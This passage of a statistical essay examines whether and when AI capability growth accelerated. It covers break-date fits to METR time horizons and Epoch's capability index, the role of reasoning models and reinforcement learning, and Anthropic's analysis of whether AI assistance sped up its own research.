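The analyst later added a chart with separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and included models that had not set records. The lines differed, which the analyst took as good evidence that reasoning was responsible for the speed-up, while noting that laboratories might have greatly expanded reinforcement learning at the same time.

This is a better test of whether reasoning helps, because anyone can sort models by how they work without looking at their horizons, and models of both types came out in the same months. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 give the cleanest comparison. V3, an ordinary language model, came out in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, came out a month later. V3's horizon was 18.5 minutes and R1's was 26.9 minutes, or 46% longer. A month of growth at the long-run rate would have added about 10%.

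The pair supports a one-time increase of about half a doubling rather than faster growth. That increase did not bring R1 to the frontier, since the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no built-in reasoning, still did slightly better.

However, the new chart is an ad hoc defence of o1 as the date of the break. Under the original claim, the line should have bent after September 2024. When it seemed to bend earlier, the analyst replaced that prediction with one that no bend date could contradict. A fair test would have required setting the rule for sorting models in advance and predicting where the next models of each type would fall.

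Sorting frontier models by type is also nearly the same as sorting them by date. No record-setting model before September 2024 was a reasoning model, and every one from December 2024 onward was. The types overlap only in September and October. Fitting a separate line to each type therefore amounts to fitting a trend whose slope and level can both change in autumn 2024, and the lines would fit well even if something else had changed the trend then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the same split predicted METR's data well, but cautions that the split is not clean, because heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of computing power while answering arrived within the same few months.

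### One series, several break dates

A second independent analyst, who also used software to choose the break date, got March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which is mainly about a broader index of capabilities, reports a 40% acceleration in METR's data in October 2024. That is within weeks of o1-preview's release, so whether the speed-up appears to coincide with o1 depends on which analysis is used.

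Epoch AI's published table of METR's horizons shows where the October date comes from. A kinked line through the record-setting models in that table bends in early October 2024, when growth rises about 40%, from 1.8 to 2.6 doublings a year. But the line leaves out GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 because the table dates them too late to count as record-setting. It lists GPT-4o under its November 2024 version, which was far below the record by then, and dates GPT-3.5 to September 2023 because METR tested a later stand-in.

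Kwa and colleagues instead date each model to its first public announcement, and they give the GPT-3.5 stand-in the original model's date. This puts GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4o in May 2024. With these dates and the same horizons, the best break moves to mid-May 2024, and growth rises from 1.6 to 2.7 doublings a year. Changing only GPT-4o's date moves the break from October to the summer.

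| Fit | Break date |
|---|---|
| First independent analyst | February or March 2024 |
| Second independent analyst, 50% horizon | March 2024 |
| Second independent analyst, 80% horizon | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI | October 2024 |
| Epoch AI's table with METR's dating rule | May 2024 |

The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for when it began. Counting the date of the kink as a parameter, a kinked line beats a straight one by about 4 BIC points with Epoch AI's dates and about 10 with METR's. The samples are small, at 15 and 17 models, and the kink dates came from a search, so the 4-point lead is weak evidence of a speed-up, though the 10-point lead is fairly strong.

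With METR's dates, o1-preview is still a possible break date. Forcing the bend to its release on 12 September 2024 increases the sum of squared errors by only 11%, too little to reject that date at the usual 5% level. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet do not settle the date either, because the old line and the faster one are only half a doubling apart by October 2024, and models typically lie about 0.4 doublings from the fitted line. Someone who had named o1-preview in advance could therefore keep that date, though someone choosing a date from the chart would more naturally pick the spring.

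*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* mentions a break around the time of o1 as one worth trying because it looks better than a straight line on METR's original graphs, which means the date was chosen by eye. The same analysis found that several smooth curves, some straight and some accelerating, fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well. If growth accelerated smoothly, there is no break date to find. However, adding the older models produces a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

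Part of the kink may come from measuring task length in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compared how long each task takes humans with how difficult it is for AI models. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are not much harder for models. A model's time horizon may therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with less improvement than a tenfold rise elsewhere would need.

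The record rose from 5 to 30 minutes between March 2023 and October 2024, and nearly all the proposed break dates fall in that period. This could easily make the speed-up seem to begin earlier or later than it did, but it does not explain why growth stayed fast above 30 minutes. From October 2024 to November 2025, the record went from 30 minutes to nearly five hours, doubling about every four months.

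### A speed-up that should end

If reinforcement learning caused the faster growth, the speed-up may be temporary. Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that training models to carry out long sequences of actions might explain the growth since 2024, and that this could be a "one-time boost" from easy gains. They thought it more likely, though, that such training would raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level.

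Others have since made the argument more definite by looking at how laboratories divide their computing power. Most training compute used to go to *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. If a laboratory spends 100 units on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, which is expensive but possible. A third would raise it to 1,100. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole compute budget.

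On this account, laboratories scaled up reinforcement learning in two large steps with little increase in total compute, so capabilities rose faster than total compute would suggest. According to notes in Epoch AI's table, reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. By the end of that year, laboratories would then have had little room left to scale up reinforcement learning without a large increase in total compute. In one version of the argument, growth in task length will therefore slow in 2026 and fully return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027.

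If growth returned to the old rate after two fast years, horizons would remain about ten times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of it. Doubling every three and a half months produces nearly seven doublings in two years, compared with about three and a half at the old rate. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicts a smaller shift, of less than a year, if the speed-up ends soon. Either way, the result is a level shift spread over a year or two. An analyst who fits a kinked line during the fast period would mistake it for a lasting change in the growth rate.

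In that post's projections, models reach month-long tasks by the end of 2027 if the recent rate continues, and by the end of 2029 at the long-run rate. If the speed-up was temporary and put progress one year ahead of the long-run trend, the date would be about the end of 2028.

The argument has an advantage over the o1 story because it predicts data that did not yet exist. It gives the direction, rough size and timing of the next change, and the timing comes from compute budgets rather than from METR's chart. If horizons are still doubling every three or four months at the end of 2027, this version of the argument is wrong. Its supporters would have to accept that deadline rather than say that reinforcement learning had more room to grow than they thought.

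A slowdown would support the argument less than it might appear to, because slower growth in total compute could also cause one. The argument would need evidence that reinforcement learning had reached a large share of compute before growth slowed, and that growth slowed earlier at the laboratories that reached that share earlier. How the date is chosen also matters. Some readers of METR's 80% chart already see a return to the old slope after o3, but they picked o3 after looking at the chart, just as others picked o1.

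Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would make progress very fast in 2025, perhaps leading to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress was faster than the historical rate, but the expansion had not produced a very large jump. This counts against a simple link between more reinforcement learning and longer horizons, though not against a smaller, temporary effect.

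METR's tasks may also be too short to show whether growth slows. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Near the limit, the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on a few long tasks, most of which have no measured human completion time. Testing the prediction in 2027 will require longer tasks, but a new set of tasks can change the trend, as Time Horizon 1.1 showed.

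## Reasoning models and the April 2024 break in Epoch's capability index

METR's chart covers mainly software tasks. A similar speed-up appears in a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI links the break in this index to reasoning models, although it dates the break to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

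### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark cannot show a long trend. Early models all score close to zero on a hard test, later ones all score close to 100%, and the test separates models only in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore joined about 40 benchmarks into one scale for about 200 models. They assume that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

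$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The expected score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases beyond that point. Because many models have results on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

The ECI's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI chart is comparable to exponential growth in task length.

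### 17 records and 5,000 candidate dates

Epoch AI dated the break as follows:

1. It computed scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. To reach back before 2023, it accepted some early models with only three benchmark results instead of the usual four.
2. It kept only the models that set a new record, which left 17.
3. It fitted a kinked line by least squares at each of 5,000 candidate dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the dates.
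4. It kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI compared this fit with a straight line using BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a similar score that adds a penalty of only 2 points for each parameter. Epoch AI correctly counted the break date as a parameter.

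| Line | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Kinked | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The kinked line fits better, but not by much. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the kinked line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. The F statistic for the kink is about 10, only just above Andrews's thresholds for a date found by search (8.7 to 9.7), and those thresholds are probably too low for a sample of 17. On these data alone, the speed-up is only fairly well supported.

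Later models have made the case much stronger. Four models set records between February and June 2026, after Epoch AI had fitted its line. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, all four are within 1.5 points of the kinked line extended forward, and 3 to 6 points above the straight one.

The date is much less certain than the speed-up. Epoch AI resampled the models, rebuilt the list of records each time and refitted the kinked line, which gave these 90% intervals:

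| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a twofold speed-up became detectable within two to three months. The real speed-up was nearly as large, but more than a year and a half later the data still narrowed its start only to a 17-month window. Ho and colleagues note that their simulations assumed a single sharp break, whereas real speed-ups may be more gradual.

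### Does the break coincide with reasoning models?

Epoch AI writes that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and with laboratories' growing focus on reinforcement learning. This is fair as a loose description of the period. The five-month gap between the best estimate and o1-preview is small compared with the width of the estimate's interval, and laboratories were presumably using more reinforcement learning before they released the results.

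The wording overstates the role of reasoning models if readers take it as evidence that they started the speed-up. Epoch AI's interval for the break ends on 19 August 2024, 24 days before o1-preview came out. "The break probably came shortly before the first reasoning models" would have described the result better.

However, the end of the interval is not a firm limit. Forcing the kink to 12 September 2024 raises the sum of squared errors by only 15%, too little to reject that date at the 5% level. The test is lenient because the earliest models are widely scattered, with Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together accounting for about three quarters of the squared errors around Epoch AI's line.

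### The flat year after GPT-4

The published scores show why the search chose April.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |

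(OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, so only the higher-scoring o1-mini counts as a record.)

The highest score on the index rose by 1.5 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then by 15 points in the eight months to o1. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), by July 2026 no later model had led for even a third as long.

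As in METR's data, the break falls at the end of a flat stretch. Epoch AI's search originally returned 9 April 2024, the release date of GPT-4 Turbo, and a small correction to the method moved the date to 8 April. GPT-4 Turbo was the last model to set a record before the climb, but hardly anyone would call it the start of a new era.

The table's May 2024 score for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.3, probably belongs to a later version of the model. Epoch AI's September 2026 data list two versions, one at 127.2 in May 2024 and the other at 132.7 in September 2024. Without the 132.3 score in May, the next record after GPT-4o is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0 in June. This correction moves the best date for the break by only about a month, to around 10 May.

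The four records before GPT-4 matter more, and their scores are very uncertain. The 90% interval for one of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, runs from 94 to 127. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. The speed-up does remain without those models, but the date of the break depends on them. With only the 13 records from GPT-4 onwards, every date between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus fits equally well, because no model set a record in between that would show when the flat stretch ended.

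On these 13 better-measured models, placing a simple kink at o1-preview's release triples the sum of squared errors, from 26 to 78. But this result depends on the assumption that the record could not jump.

### How a jump moves the kink

Suppose that a new method raises scores at time $T$ by a one-off jump $J$ and also increases the slope by $c$. Before $T$, the trend is $a + bt$. Afterwards it is

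$$a + b\,t + J + c\,(t - T)$$

If each segment of a kinked line follows its own part of the data, the two meet where $J + c\,(t - T) = 0$:

$$t^{*} = T - \frac{J}{c}$$

A jump therefore moves the fitted kink earlier by about $J/c$. For example, a jump of 2 points with a slope increase of 8 points a year moves it three months earlier. The kinked line then fits badly only between $t^{*}$ and $T$, which adds little to the total error if few models came out in that period. If several did, the fitted kink moves back towards $T$.

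The 17 records can illustrate this, assuming the trend really did break on 12 September 2024. Separate lines through the nine earlier records and the eight later ones have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of 4.7 points between them. The formula gives a shift of 4.7/5.2, or 0.9 years, which would put the kink in October 2023.

That shift is too large, because four of the records came out between October 2023 and September 2024 and lie near the earlier line. A more exact check is to remove the noise by moving every model onto the line it belongs to, and then find the best-fitting kinked line. That line bends around the end of March 2024, less than two weeks from Epoch AI's date. A September break with a jump would therefore look almost exactly like Epoch AI's April kink.

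This does not show that there was a jump, because a real kink in April would look much the same. The fits to all 17 records are too close to choose between them:

| Fit | Sum of squared errors | BIC if the date was fixed in advance | BIC if the date came from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 237 | 50.4 (no date) | 50.4 (no date) |
| Smooth acceleration (quadratic) | 180 | 48.6 (no date) | 48.6 (no date) |
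| Kink, 8 April 2024 | 138 | – | 47.0 |
| Kink, 12 September 2024 | 159 | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| Jump only, 12 September 2024 | 161 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Jump and new slope, 12 September 2024 | 133 | 46.3 | 49.1 |

If someone had chosen September before looking at the data, all three September fits would be about as good as the April kink. If September was also chosen from the data, the April kink is ahead by only about two points. A smooth curve with no break is only 1.6 points behind the April kink. Epoch AI had not tested smooth exponential growth and left that for future work. On the 13 records from GPT-4 onwards, a jump and new slope in September give a sum of squared errors of 26.5, against 26.4 for the best kink.

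The 2026 records do rule out one row of the table, a jump with no change of slope. That row implies about 156 points by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, so the pace must have increased too.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI returned to the question with a wider comparison that allowed both jumps and smooth acceleration. It used four measures of capability:

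- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that requires models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and one was a line that could bend once if BIC favoured a break. Five were smooth accelerations, ranging from a mild logarithmic one to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The last, the *reasoning split*, was a pair of independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

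Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain point, measured the curve's errors on the models that followed, then added one more model and repeated the process. This method, called *expanding-window validation*, penalises curves that fit noise, because they usually predict badly. The main test was the error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance.

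A chart of records can also appear to speed up just because companies release models more often. Epoch AI therefore repeated the tests using only the main numbered releases of three large laboratories, and using daily values instead of individual releases. Its main conclusions did not change.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several smooth accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

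Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this result with data from 1 September 2026. The record among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The two trend lines are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-preview came out, and they cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. Epoch AI's later estimates therefore also contain the kind of jump that would make a kink appear too early.

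### Models without reasoning also sped up

The jump is supported by the scores of DeepSeek's V3, at 133.1, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, at 139.7. The 6.6-point gain is more than a year's progress at the rate for non-reasoning models. At roughly 5 points per doubling, it would correspond to more than one doubling of METR's time horizon, but R1's measured horizon was only half a doubling longer than V3's. Reasoning seems to have helped more on the ECI's benchmarks than on METR's tasks.

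The evidence that reasoning changed the *pace* is weaker. The rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is an average of two very different years:

| Period | Record among non-reasoning models | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 0.3 |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) to GPT-4.5 (137.6) | 11.1 |

In the second year, models without built-in reasoning improved almost as fast as reasoning models did later. Laboratories may have used what they learned from reasoning models to train models such as GPT-4.5. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, almost three months before o1-preview, scored 130.0, which is already a rate of about 11 points a year.

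The strongest reason to doubt that the release of reasoning models started the speed-up is that progress also quickened among non-reasoning models. Differences between the two types cannot explain a change of pace within one of them. The scores best fit a speed-up in early 2024, for reasons that remain unclear, followed by a further jump in the autumn from reasoning models.

This reading is uncertain because it depends on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. If the true score was near the bottom of that range, the record rose steadily through 2023 and the flat year was mostly measurement error. GPT-4 may also have been so far ahead that rivals needed a year to catch up, in which case the flat year is weak evidence about the pace of the whole field.

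### Is the reasoning split prespecified?

As with METR's data, an analyst can sort models by type without knowing their scores, which is one feature of a prespecified break. But the break is post hoc by the definition used here, because Epoch AI chose to sort models this way in 2026, after its earlier study had found a speed-up and linked it to reasoning models. It could have sorted them by company, size or ability to use tools instead.

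Expanding-window validation does not solve this problem, because it stops later data from affecting a curve's coefficients but not from affecting the choice of curves. The ECI tests begin in June 2024, before any reasoning models had come out, so nobody outside the laboratories could have drawn a separate line for them. For the line with one possible bend, the break was estimated only from the data available at each step. The reasoning split was chosen with knowledge of later releases, so its better predictions partly reflect hindsight.

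How much this matters depends on how surprising the choice of reasoning models was. They were the most discussed development of late 2024, and a researcher might well have picked them without seeing any charts. If someone had predicted on 12 September 2024 that the record would jump and then rise faster, the F statistic for that prediction on the 17 records would be 5.1, with a p-value of about 2%. If the date had instead been found by searching the data, the same fit would not pass Andrews's 5% threshold.

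Newer models are no longer a good test of the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning line ends in February 2025. Later records can confirm that progress is still fast, but they cannot show how fast non-reasoning models would have improved over the same period.

Even a good prediction would not show that reasoning was the cause, because the other changes in those months fall on the same side of the split, as Epoch AI cautions.

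### WeirdML and the choice of benchmarks

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. On this benchmark, models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch AI proposed it after seeing the result.

The result is also weak evidence against a break. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to estimate the old slope well. Its scores also rise slowly as capability increases. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Noise can therefore hide the same improvement more easily on WeirdML.

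The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

One critic of capability indices suggests that the benchmarks themselves may have caused part of the break. Many new tests appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests. If these tests favour what reasoning models do best, the index would rise faster even if general capability did not. METR's measure also combines older, easier tasks with newer, harder ones, so it could have the same distortion.

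WeirdML fits this account, since the mix of subjects in a single benchmark is fixed. The evidence, which the critic calls far from conclusive, does not show that all of the speed-up is an artefact. However, it means that the ECI and METR's time horizon are not independent confirmations of a break in 2024.

### The November 2026 revision

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it estimates the ECI. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the main benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The new method keeps the same S-shaped formula and the same two anchor models, but it estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. It uses no information about release dates or computing power, so it does not build a trend into the scores.

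The documentation gives no new break date, so there is no evidence yet that the revision moves it. Earlier updates suggest that small changes in the scores matter little. Between the original study and September 2026, the estimates for GPT-4, o1-mini and o1 each changed by less than half a point. More accurate scores would also not fill the main gap in the data, which is the year after GPT-4 when no model set a record.

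The new method could still affect the date through the strongest models. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to one weakness, the handling of perfect scores. The formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI replaces these scores with 99.9%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the formula places a model with that score 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Using 99% instead would place it 22 points above.

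The choice matters most for recent models, which have more near-perfect scores. Raising their estimates would steepen the later line, so the kink where it meets the earlier line would come later, closer to o1-preview's release. Lowering them would do the opposite.

It also makes the newest records harder to interpret. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's September trend predicted about 168 for that month, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, but Epoch fitted that trend to the old version of the index.

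## Claude Mythos Preview: a possible break at the end of the data

Two years of later models support the 2024 break in capability scores. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a new upward bend that depended mainly on one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for cyber defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of the model, also considers whether AI had begun to speed up AI research.

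### How Anthropic measured the bend

Anthropic used its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It combines benchmarks in the same way as Epoch AI's public index, but most of its several hundred benchmarks are internal. Most of its roughly 300 models come from Epoch AI's data. Few models and tests link the internal and public results, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

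To look for a change of pace, Anthropic did the following:

1. It took the best score for each of its models and kept only the models that set a new company record.
2. It chose one of these models as the break and fitted a line to the scores on each side.
3. It divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the *slope ratio*.
4. It repeated this for each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

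The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic's chart gives these slopes for the two ends of the range, in AECI points a year:

| Break at | Time from break to Mythos Preview | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.4 months | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.0 months | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratios differ so much because they spread the same surplus over different lengths of time. Suppose the old line has slope $b$, the newest model lies $J$ points above it, and the break came $L$ years earlier. If the later line starts on the old one and runs straight to the newest model, then

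$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{J}{bL}$$

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the old trend line. At that line's slope of 13.6 points a year, this is a lead of about five months. If the break was at Opus 4.6, $L$ is 0.17 years and the ratio of the new slope to the old is about 3.6. If the break was at Opus 4.5, the new line also has to pass close to Opus 4.6. Assuming Opus 4.6 lay on the old trend, the best fit then gives a ratio of about 1.9.

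These results are close to the published ones. The higher ratio describes the same leap, calculated on the assumption that the pace changed in February rather than November.

### One point above the line

A conventional search would not have tested for a break at Opus 4.6, because such searches leave out the last 15% of observations and only one of Anthropic's nine record-setting models came after Opus 4.6. If the break is placed at Opus 4.6, an error of one point in Mythos Preview's score changes the ratio by about 0.4. The score was also unusually uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the model well.

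A single point is also not enough to tell a level shift from a new slope. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, later models should stay about 6 points above the old line. After another six months, they should be about 11 points above it if growth sped up by a factor of 1.9 at Opus 4.5, or about 23 points above it if growth sped up by a factor of 3.6 at Opus 4.6. In April 2026, all three explanations fitted the data about equally well.

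The noise in the public index gives a rough idea of how surprising the surplus was. The index's 13 better-measured records typically lie about 1.7 points from the fitted line. If Anthropic's scores are equally noisy, a new model would land at least 5.8 points above or below the extended line about 4% of the time, even without a break. That would be fairly good evidence of a break if Anthropic had planned to test only this model. But people look for a speed-up or a plateau at every major release, and over eight releases the chance of at least one such departure without a break is about 28%.

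Anthropic introduced the slope ratio with this model, which adds to the concern about selection. However, it was already looking for signs of acceleration before the leap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied on unpublished internal monitoring for such signs. For the April analysis, Anthropic also recalculated the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. This is the right check for the problem, but Anthropic gave no figures for the result.

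### A larger model, other benchmarks or chance

Soon afterwards, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months. He thought the most plausible causes were chance and a large increase in training compute. Anthropic had also been behind on the public index, so it may simply have caught up.

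His evidence for more compute is that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. A company can make such a jump occasionally but not every few months, so this explanation implies a level shift. Another analyst guessed that Anthropic trained the model with about $10^{27}$ operations, which is roughly on the long-run trend in training compute for frontier models but could still have been a large jump for Anthropic.

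Opus 4.7, from the smaller Opus family, offers a partial test of whether Mythos Preview's size explained its lead. It scored only 1.0 point above the old line, within the margin of error, as expected if size was the explanation. The result is also evidence against a general improvement in Anthropic's methods, although the two models came out too close together for help from Mythos Preview to have made much difference. The slope ratio calculation left out Opus 4.7, the most useful new observation, because it did not beat Mythos Preview's record.

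The choice of benchmarks is harder to assess. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other multi-step tasks than the public one, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Outside analysts put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the public scale, close to the trend since 2024. But as one of Todd's readers pointed out, they converted Anthropic's own scores to get this figure, so it doesn't show how the model does on a different mix of tests. The figure still suggests that the model stood out less among all companies' models than among Anthropic's, which supports the idea that Anthropic was catching up.

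Todd also reports that Anthropic set the scale incorrectly by giving 130 points to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. This kind of error shifts or stretches all the scores together, so it changes comparisons with the public index but not the ratio of two slopes.

Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. It found that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks and models, but it also reported that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and methods.

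### Anthropic's case for human research

Anthropic accepted that its models' progress had sped up, but concluded that AI assistance had not doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic shared more details with external reviewers but did not publish them because they would reveal its research. Readers therefore cannot check whether these gains account for the whole speed-up.

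Anthropic also argued that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI must have come mainly from earlier models. This argument rules out Mythos Preview as the cause of its own leap, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could still have contributed.

Staff reported several cases of Mythos Preview making a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into these reports and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or that the model had carried out an approach a person had specified.

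The remaining argument is about how much research speeds up when researchers become more productive. Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Testing new ideas also takes computing power, so overall progress speeds up by less. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace of progress, and thought that doubling it would require a gain of about 40-fold.

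Todd is more sceptical of the survey but less sceptical of the effect. He cites an estimate by Greenblatt that researchers were really about 1.6 times as productive, and calculates that this would speed up progress about 1.2 times. Suppose the speed-up is the productivity gain raised to a fixed power. Todd's figures imply a power of about 0.39, and Anthropic's about 0.19:

| Productivity gain | Speed-up, from Todd's figures | Speed-up, from Anthropic's figures |
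|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 40 times | 4.2 times | 2.0 times |

AI assistance is not a likely explanation for Mythos Preview under either version. Before its release, the median staff estimate of the gain from Opus 4.6 was twofold, which would produce a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.3 times. Staff may also have overestimated the gain. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and well-calibrated answers are hard to get. The two versions differ much more for later models, because doubling the pace requires a sixfold gain in one and a 40-fold gain in the other.

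### Did Anthropic set the test in advance?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, already had a threshold for accelerated research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The acceleration would count only if it came from automating research.

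The policy therefore specified the size of the change beforehand, but not the date of the break, the index or the earlier period for comparison. These omissions matter because the reported range includes the threshold of 2. The ratio is just below the threshold with a break at Opus 4.5 and more than twice the threshold with a break at Opus 4.6, so the result of the test depends on which date the analyst chooses.

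The requirement about the cause left more room for judgement. Anthropic could accept a ratio above 2 and still conclude that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the gains to people. It was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

A version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 defined the comparison better. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to compute or other inputs. This is a firmer test for later models, but it still includes no method for dating the change, and Anthropic wrote it after the bend had appeared.

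### Six months more data

METR examined the question at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It had access to internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The major limitation of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for outside readers is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

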